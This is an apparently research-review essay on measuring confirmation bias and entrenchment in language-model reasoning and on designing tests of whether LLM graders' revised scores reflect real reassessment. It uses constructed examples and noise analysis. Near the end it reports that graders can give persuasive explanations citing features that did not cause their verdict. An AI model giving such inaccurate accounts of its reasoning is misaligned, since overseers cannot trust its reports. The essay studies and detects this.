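Across all areas and both kinds of reasoning, He and colleagues report average scores of 0.082 (95% interval ±0.018) with the prompt to hold on to the existing belief, 0.075 (±0.014) with no prompt and 0.072 (±0.018) with the critical-thinking prompt. The intervals largely overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference when the same models answer the same questions under each prompt. A separate regression found that the prompt to hold on to the existing belief was clearly worse than the other two conditions, and that the difference between those two was small and not significant.

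The averages also seem to count negative scores as positive. For the paper decisions with chain of thought, the published average of 0.086 matches the scores only if the three negative ones lose their minus signs. With the signs kept, the average is 0.057. Averaging all the published scores with their signs gives 0.064 for the prompt to hold on to the existing belief, 0.070 for no prompt and 0.066 for the critical thinking prompt, so the order of the three conditions also depends on how one treats the negative scores.

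Separating the areas is more informative. This table gives the average chain-of-thought score over the six models, with signs included.

| Area | Hold | No prompt | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Contested opinions | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Paper decisions | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

The critical-thinking prompt lowered the average score in forecasting, mostly because Gemini's score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Three of the other models had higher scores with the prompt. On the paper decisions, the prompt made no difference on average with chain of thought. With debate, the average score was higher with the prompt (0.165) than without it (0.123).

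He and colleagues suggest that training has already given these models most of the benefit of a critical-thinking prompt. This explanation would be more convincing if the scores without that prompt were near zero. Another explanation is that the instruction is too general, like the advice to be objective, which did little to reduce bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's students. Either way, adding a line about critical thinking to a grader's prompt is unlikely to help much.

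### Predictable changes and accuracy

He and colleagues also checked whether models with more predictable changes of view were less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

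Becoming more confident without good reason makes the Brier score worse. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each event in a group, and 70% of them happen. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it raises its estimates to 90%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, no better than always predicting 50%. But if 90% of the events happen, the same move from 70% to 90% improves the score from 0.13 to 0.09. The Martingale Score alone can't distinguish between these cases.

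In forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with more predictable changes of view tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. The relationship remained after He and colleagues controlled for area, model, prompt and kind of reasoning.

The experiment doesn't show that entrenchment causes inaccuracy, although the paper presents it as evidence of this. The experiment varied the prompts, but a prompt that forbids any mention of the opposing view could make forecasts worse and changes more predictable without one causing the other. The analysis also uses the absolute value of the Martingale Score, which treats moving away from the first belief as just as bad as moving further towards it. The paper's charts also show that reasoning moved beliefs slightly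 closer to the truth on average, even though the changes were predictable.

The paper is inconsistent about whether entrenchment is linked to lower accuracy in paper review. In the results section, He and colleagues report this link for both forecasting and paper review. In the limitations section, they write that they did not demonstrate a correlation in paper review, and they attribute this to noise in the real acceptance decisions. That explanation is plausible, because in an experiment they cite from another conference, two committees' decisions on the same papers had a correlation of only 0.58. However, noise would only explain why a link is hard to detect, and is not evidence that one exists.

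*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a later research post, uses the Martingale Score to measure confirmation bias and repeats the claim that a higher score predicts worse performance in both forecasting and academic review. But the post also compares system prompts and finds no correlation between their accuracy in the two areas. A prompt that improves forecasts may therefore do nothing for reviews, and we should not assume that the link found in forecasting applies to graders.

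### Who reads the beliefs

GPT-4o read each chain of thought and gave a probability after every step, plus one at the start for the belief before any reasoning. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, and the models under test did not report their own beliefs. The scores therefore measure how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's probabilities, which may differ from how confident the model that wrote the reasoning was.

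GPT-4o also filled in all the probabilities in one reply, with the whole chain of thought in its prompt. The instructions said to base each probability only on the steps up to that point, but the later steps could still influence it. If the reasoning ends in acceptance for one paper and rejection for another, GPT-4o might put the first beliefs at 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.50 for both, and the last ones at 0.80 and 0.20. The higher first belief then rises and the lower one falls, so the Martingale Score is strongly positive even if the reasoning was fair. Getting each probability from a separate call that includes only the steps up to that point would prevent this.

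GPT-4o's own opinions could have a similar effect. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rate how persuasive an argument is, and attributes 88% of the failures it analyses to ratings inflated by the judge's own beliefs. It finds the same problem in essay grading and debate judging. If GPT-4o is more easily convinced by arguments it already agrees with, some of the entrenchment comes from GPT-4o rather than the model it was reading.

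He et al. checked their reader, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people who each read about 20 problems. Its probabilities correlated with the other models' at 0.75 to 0.78, and with the two people's at 0.88 and 0.72. They conclude that bias in the reader is very unlikely to explain the results. But the other readers did the same task, so they could have made the same mistakes. Readers can also agree fairly well on the level of a belief but disagree on how it changes, and the slope depends on the changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, raise the same concern about model judges in general, whose scores can change when a developer replaces only the judge. Recalculating the Martingale Scores with each reader would be a stronger check.

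### Reasoning models and new evidence

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the six, was significantly less entrenched than the others overall, and its changes of belief were more likely to be in the right direction. On the paper decisions, though, its chain-of-thought scores were still between 0.060 and 0.069. He et al. say they lacked the resources to study reasoning models systematically.

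*DERELAB* (2026) gives some further evidence from logic puzzles in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Several models correctly classified a new fact as weakening a conclusion, but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed. The fact-checking judges similarly listed opposing evidence and then chose one side anyway.

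The other follow-up work from 2026 applies the martingale property to new tasks instead of repeating the original experiments. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The models' beliefs drifted at first, violating the property, and then settled. The models received no new information between answers, so an ideal reasoner would have had no reason to change its beliefs.

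In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of entrenchment: models reacted too strongly to new results, most of all the first ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned batches of experiments, such as choosing the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Their Martingale Scores were negative at every step, even after the researchers corrected for random errors in measuring the models' beliefs, which push the score below zero on their own.

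This study also partly addressed the concern about relying on a model to read the beliefs. GPT-5-mini inferred one set of beliefs from the models' reasoning, and the researchers derived a second set from the experiments the models chose. The two sets had a correlation of 0.76, and both showed overreaction.

Akke and colleagues confirmed the result with a test from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). An ideal reasoner who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up more certain. For a yes/no question, the squared changes in p, the believed probability of "yes", should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is largest when p is 0.50. Suppose a grader's belief that an essay should pass goes from 0.50 to 0.80, back to 0.50, then to 0.80 again. The squared changes add up to 0.27, but p(1 − p) has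 fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. A grader whose beliefs often move like this is changing its mind more than its evidence warrants.

The two sets of results can both be right, because He and colleagues gave their models nothing new to consider, while Akke and colleagues supplied new data at every step. A grader that reconsiders the same essay is more like the case He and colleagues studied, and becomes more like the other case when it receives a reviewer's report. A developer may need to test both situations, because a grader could hold its view too firmly in one and give it up too easily in the other.

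None of these tests can show why a grader's view of a single essay changed. If the grader's probability that an essay should pass rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the rise may reflect a strong argument that the grader missed at first, or it may only restate the first impression. A positive slope over hundreds of essays would make the second explanation more likely in general, but explaining the change for one essay requires reading what the grader wrote between the two judgements.

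## A worked test of whether a second score reflects new reasoning

When a grader scores the same work again, it may change its score for two reasons. In reassessment, it changes the score because of considerations about the work itself. In amplification, it moves the score further in the direction of the first score without any new information about the work. One changed score isn't enough to tell which happened, but the two produce different patterns over many essays.

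### Four constructed essays

The numbers in this example are invented. Two graders estimate the probability that each of four essays deserves to pass, and both give the same first answers. A true label of 1 means the essay deserves to pass.

| Essay | True label | First answer, both graders | Grader A, second answer | Grader B, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
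| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Grader A doubled the distance between each answer and 0.5. Its changes are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, which equal the first answers' deviations from their mean. The slope of change on first answer is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1. The essays stay in the same order, and no verdict changes if the pass mark is 0.5. Someone could compute A's second answers from its first ones without reading the essays.

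Grader B's changes are −0.1, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, which give a slope of −0.02 ÷ 0.10 = −0.2. B now ranks essay 2 above essay 3 and has reversed its verdict on both.

Both graders start with a Brier score of (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09) ÷ 4 = 0.225. A's score worsens to 0.25, and B's improves to 0.065.

A better Brier score does not by itself show reassessment, because amplification can improve calibration without any new reasoning. Suppose that only essays 3 and 4 deserve to pass, so the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. The first answers then have a Brier score of 0.125, and A's second answers improve it to 0.05. A's first answers already had the essays in the right order but were too close to 0.5, so doubling every distance from 0.5 made them more accurate. B's score worsens to 0.265, even though B is the grader that revised its judgments of particular essays.

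### What the first answer does not predict

A better test is to predict each second answer from the first with a straight line and look at the remainder, which is the actual second answer minus the predicted one. For A, the line predicts every second answer exactly, so the remainder is zero for all four essays. For B, the best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.8 × (first answer − 0.5).

| Essay | True label | B's second answer | Predicted from the first | Remainder |
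|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.42 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 | +0.14 |

B's remainder averages +0.21 for the essays that deserve to pass and −0.21 for the others. Someone who knew B's first answers could therefore judge the essays better by also looking at its second answers, whereas A's second answers would add nothing to its first.

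With the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, A's remainder is still zero, although its Brier score improved. B's remainder averages −0.07 for the essays that deserve to pass and +0.07 for the others, so its second answers contain something new, but it shifts the scores slightly in the wrong direction. Checking whether the new part of a second answer is right requires true labels, but checking whether there is a new part does not.

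Four essays are too few to show anything about a real grader, because with two passes and two fails, a completely random remainder would put both passes above both fails one time in six.

### How noise misleads the slope

A grader that scored every item twice, with no new reasoning in between, could also produce B's slope of −0.2. Suppose each score is the sum of an item's quality and noise that varies between repeats, both measured from their averages. "Quality" here means the grader's own long-run average for the item, which may differ from what the item deserves. If quality has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.25, the scores have a variance of 1.25.

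The first score is x = q + e, where q is quality, with variance 1, and e is independent noise, with variance 0.25. A second score from a fresh call is y = q + e′, where e′ is new independent noise, so the change is e′ − e. An item that scored high by luck the first time will tend to score lower the second time, so the covariance between the change and the first score is negative, at −0.25. The slope from regressing the change on the first score is −0.25 ÷ 1.25 = −0.2.

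A grader that copies its first scores changes nothing, so its slope is 0. If a grader instead moves every score to 1.2 times its original distance from the average, a score that started x points from the average changes by 0.2x, so the slope is +0.2.

These slopes are misleading because the copying grader gets the score of an ideal reasoner, while the grader that scored the work afresh seems to have overcorrected. Noise also lowers the slope, which makes amplification harder to detect. If the first beliefs that He and colleagues recorded contained independent random errors, their mostly positive Martingale Scores were too low.

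The solution is to collect another first score in a separate fresh call, z = q + e″, and never show it to the grader. The developer then measures the change from z, but still uses x, the score that the grader could see, as the predictor:

corrected slope = covariance of (y − z) with x ÷ variance of x

The covariance of z with x is 1, because they share the item's quality but not its noise.

| How the grader produces y | Covariance of y with x | Ordinary slope | Corrected slope |
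|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fresh score | 1.00 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Copy of the first score | 1.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First score stretched by 1.2 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Copying is now visible, because an item that scored one point above the mean the first time averages only 0.8 points above it in the long run, so a copy leaves the item 0.2 points too high. If the developer swapped x and z, measuring the change from x and using z as the predictor, the three slopes would be 0, 0 and 0.16, and copying would be invisible again.

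This part of the test needs no human labels, but it needs many items. With these variances, 100 items give a margin of error of about ±0.12 on the corrected slope, which is barely enough to distinguish copying from fresh scoring. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 takes about 600 items. Averaging several fresh scores to get z would also reduce it.

A grader can get a corrected slope of zero without rereading the work, for example by multiplying every first score's distance from the average by 0.8. Its remainder would then also be zero, so the two measures should be used together.

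Noise also makes the remainder harder to interpret. In the constructed case, the remainder of an independent fresh score has a correlation of about 0.30 with quality, even though the grader only scored the item twice. The second score adds information because its noise differs from the first score's. A developer should credit a review with new reasoning only if the review's remainder is more informative than a fresh score's.

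### How much graders vary between repeats

The ordinary slope that noise alone produces depends on reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between items:

slope from noise alone = reliability − 1

In the constructed case, reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a convention from psychological testing that reliability above 0.7 is acceptable. At 0.7, measurement error makes up 30% of the variance, and noise alone would produce a slope of −0.3.

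*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 repeats on each of 29 questions with two small, older OpenAI models. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise alone should give slopes of about −0.42 and −0.23. A slope of zero from GPT-4o-mini would mean that the noise in its first scores had carried over into its second ones, even though that slope would look ideal.

The same model can be much noisier on one task than on another. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well Qwen 3 agreed with itself over three runs. Alpha was close to 0.8 on a benchmark of factual consistency in summaries, but 0.563 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, where Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Every grader tested was also unreliable on the fluency of summaries. A developer therefore can't assume that the noise measured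 on one criterion will be the same on another.

Reliability also falls when items are similar in quality. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty across runs was small compared with the differences between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. Successive drafts of one report probably differ just as little, so most of the score change in a revision loop may be noise.

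Much of the noise comes from temperature, which the developer controls. Sunkavalli repeated essay scoring at temperatures of 0.7 and 0, and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to temperature, depending on the grader. Average severity hardly changed. But some graders still vary at a temperature of 0. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three models score 15 Thai bar exam answers three times at that setting, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. On one answer, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores had a standard deviation of 1.16.

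A grader as repeatable as Claude was in that experiment is harder to test. If a fresh call always returns the same score, copying the earlier score and scoring afresh give identical numbers, and even the corrected slope is zero for both. To tell them apart, the developer has to raise the temperature or change the score that the grader sees.

Scores with low noise can also be wrong. Sunkavalli's graders were each consistent, but each erred in its own direction. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore compares the repeated scores of two small open models with human ratings as well as with each other.

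Noise can also come from the hosting provider. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two providers with the same prompts and the most deterministic setting, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims, or 22%. Among the claims with conflicting evidence, 28 went from a one-sided verdict to "conflicting" and only 5 went the other way. Xu sent each claim only once per provider, so some of the 22% may be variation that would also appear between repeat runs on one provider. Still, a developer comparing two prompts should send both through the same provider, preferably in mixed order, because a difference between providers could look like an effect of the prompt.

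### The comparison arms

The slope and the remainder describe how second scores behave, but a developer needs an experiment to find out what caused them. For each item, the developer collects the first scores x and z in fresh calls, then requests a second score in six versions, or arms:

- **Hidden:** the work and the rubric, with no earlier score. This gives the baseline for noise, as the hidden answers with blank advice did for Kumaran and colleagues.
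- **Shown:** the same prompt plus x, presented as the grader's own earlier score.
- **Shown with a reconsideration prompt:** the same again, with an instruction to review the score.
- **Random score:** a randomly chosen score in place of x, similar to the prior scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues used.
- **Counterarguments from the right item:** x, followed by reasons against it that a separate call wrote about this piece of work.
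- **Counterarguments from another item:** x, followed by reasons that a separate call wrote about a different piece of work.

Comparing the hidden and shown arms measures the effect of seeing the earlier score. If the corrected slope is 0 when the score is hidden and 0.2 when it is shown, the grader probably scores afresh in the first case and copies the earlier score in the second. A slope of 0.1 would be consistent with a grader that averages its old score with a new one.

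The random score gives the clearest measure of anchoring, and the anchoring index shows how much weight the grader gives it. Drawing the random scores from the first scores of other items keeps them realistic, but some will be implausible for the work being graded, and the grader may dismiss them. A milder version randomly adds half a point to x or subtracts half a point from it. The resulting change in the second score, relative to that half point, measures how much weight the grader gives a believable score.

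Adding the reconsideration prompt tests the instruction itself if the grader can reason at the same length in every arm. Otherwise, the review might help only because the grader wrote more before answering. The important comparison is between the reviewed scores and the fresh scores from the hidden arm. If the reviewed scores predict the human labels no better, the developer can skip the review and make a fresh call.

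Comparing the two counterargument arms shows how much of a score change depends on what the criticism says. If an average first score of 4.0 falls to 3.4 after counterarguments about the right essay and to 3.5 after counterarguments about another essay, five-sixths of the fall occurs even when the criticism doesn't apply. The borrowed criticism should come from another answer to the same assignment and match the original in length, tone and severity. If it mentions things that are obviously not in the essay, a grader could reject it and still be easily swayed by more plausible criticism.

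If the score falls only when the counterarguments are about the essay being graded, the grader responded to their content. But a persuasive false objection to that essay would also lower the score, so checking whether the counterarguments are true again requires a label.

### From results to readings

In this table, "noise share" is 1 minus the grader's reliability, which is 0.2 in the constructed case. A remainder is "useful" if it predicts the human labels.

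| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Corrected slope near zero; remainder about as useful as in the hidden arm | A second independent reading, no better than a fresh call |
| Corrected slope equal to the noise share; no remainder | Copying |
| Corrected slope above the noise share; no remainder | Amplification, even if the Brier score improves |
| Second scores follow the random score | Anchoring on the number |
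| More changes with the reconsideration prompt; remainder no more useful than in the hidden arm | The prompt causes changes without improving judgement |
| Remainder more useful than in the hidden arm | Reassessment |
| Both sets of counterarguments move scores equally | A reaction to being criticised |
| Only the right counterarguments move scores, and they move them towards the labels | Reassessment in response to the arguments |

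Real graders will often mix these patterns. A grader might reassess weak essays but amplify its scores for strong ones, and the average slope would then describe neither group well. Plotting the score changes against the first scores should reveal this.

A general shift in verdicts can also look like reassessment if the developer checks only one kind of item. When Xu had GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence first, it made 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims labelled as conflicting, but it also called 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims conflicting. Much of its apparent improvement was therefore a general shift towards calling claims conflicting. gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims without calling more one-sided claims conflicting. That looks more like better judgement, although the margin of error on the drop of 14 only just excludes zero.

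### Scores near the ends of the scale

A probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but can fall by 0.95. Random changes near 0 or 1 therefore tend to move scores inwards, which makes the slope more negative. Grader A's rule of doubling the distance from 0.5 would give impossible probabilities for any first answer below 0.25 or above 0.75, so a real amplifying grader has to amplify less near 0 and 1. The developer can describe this amplification in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. The test for an ideal reasoner should still use probabilities, because the martingale property doesn't generally hold for log-odds.

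Some graders also avoid the lowest and highest scores when the work deserves them. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the 597 drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5.

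A wrong score for a drawing at either end of the scale can only err inwards, so any imperfect grader would make some errors towards the middle. But an image model trained on such drawings made these errors less often than GPT-5 (25.6% against 34.0%). Showing 30 example drawings with their scores to GPT-5 raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings and from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical terms from the prompt didn't fix the problem, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

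Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can give a 5 but is reluctant to, because it gave that score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. However, it gave a 5 to only 22 drawings that deserved one. If GPT-5 were only reluctant, it should still have given more 5s to the better drawings, so it may have been unable to tell the top two levels apart.

When a grader first avoids the ends of the scale, its later corrections can look like amplification. In a constructed example, four essays deserve 0, 2, 3 and 5. The grader first gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, then on review gives them 0, 2, 3 and 5. All the second scores are right, but the slope of the change in score against the first score is +0.6. The grader may have examined the essays again, or it may have followed a fixed rule that turns every 1 into a 0 and every 4 into a 5.

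The remainders from a straight-line fit would mislead here, because a rule that changes only the end scores is not linear. The remainders are −0.1, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, which have a weak positive correlation (about 0.12) with the scores the essays deserve, even though the second scores add no information to the first. On a short scale, comparing items that got the same first score is safer. If some of the 4s become 5s and others stay at 4, and the ones that rise are the better essays, the grader has used something besides its first score.

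A grader that instead moves its scores towards the middle on review will have a negative slope, just as a noisy grader does. The slope is also hard to interpret when a grader uses very few distinct scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5s and 7.5s to the 15 bar exam answers in the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, although the scale allowed half points from 0 to 10. A grader confined to two scores can't show amplification, because a 7.5 can only stay the same or fall. Its slope will be zero or negative however it reached its second scores.

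### Few human labels, and labels that disagree

How much the developer can learn from the remainder depends on the labels they compare it with. An estimated correlation of 0.30 from 100 labelled items has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. With 15 items, the same estimate has an interval of about −0.25 to 0.70, so the second scores could be useless or excellent.

Experts may also disagree about what score an answer deserves. Three trained examiners scored the Thai bar exam answers, and they gave 1, 7 and 8 to one that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The official grading rules don't cover that case. If a grader raised its score from 5 to 7, two examiners would say it had corrected the score and the third would say it had made the score worse. Of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested, 22 scored such answers close to the majority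 view and none consistently took the minority view, so agreement among graders can't show which view is right.

Reviewers can agree on most items and still produce no usable labels for the category being studied. In Xu's study, two reviewers judged whether the verdict on each of 20 fact-checking claims should preserve a conflict in the evidence. They agreed on 15 claims, all of which both considered not conflicting. One reviewer marked three of the other claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common, so the check produced no agreed examples of the conflicting claims Xu was studying.

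A developer can create more labels by copying essays that experts have checked and planting one mistake in each copy, such as a wrong date. A counterargument that points out the wrong date is then true of the altered copy and false of the original, so a grader that reassesses should lower its score only for the copy. This tests whether the grader can verify an objection, but not whether it can weigh a subtle one about structure or argument.

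### Reasons that may not have caused the change

A grader's explanation is not enough to show that a higher second score reflects new reasoning, even if the grader writes that it had overlooked a strong paragraph. Tapwal and colleagues warn that a grader can write a persuasive explanation citing features of the text that played no part in the verdict, which they call rationalization bias. Their experiment with swapped source labels can expose it. If the verdict changes with the label but the explanation mentions only accuracy and style, the explanation has omitted the label's effect on the verdict.

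A grader may also recognise a reason without acting on it. Two of Xu's judges gave a one-sided verdict, then identified a conflict in a separate call. But Xu points out that this shows only that the models could recognise the conflict when asked about it, not that they had used it while reaching the verdict.

A developer can test a stated reason by changing the feature it mentions. Suppose a grader raises an essay's score from 3.0 to 3.8 and cites the strong third paragraph as the reason. The developer replaces that paragraph with a weak one and repeats both rounds of scoring several times in fresh calls. If the second score is still about 0.8 higher than the first, the paragraph probably didn't cause the rise. If the rise disappears, the paragraph mattered, though the edit may also have changed the first score or damaged the essay's flow. Replacing a different paragraph of similar length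 with an equally weak one would show how much of the effect comes from editing the essay at all.
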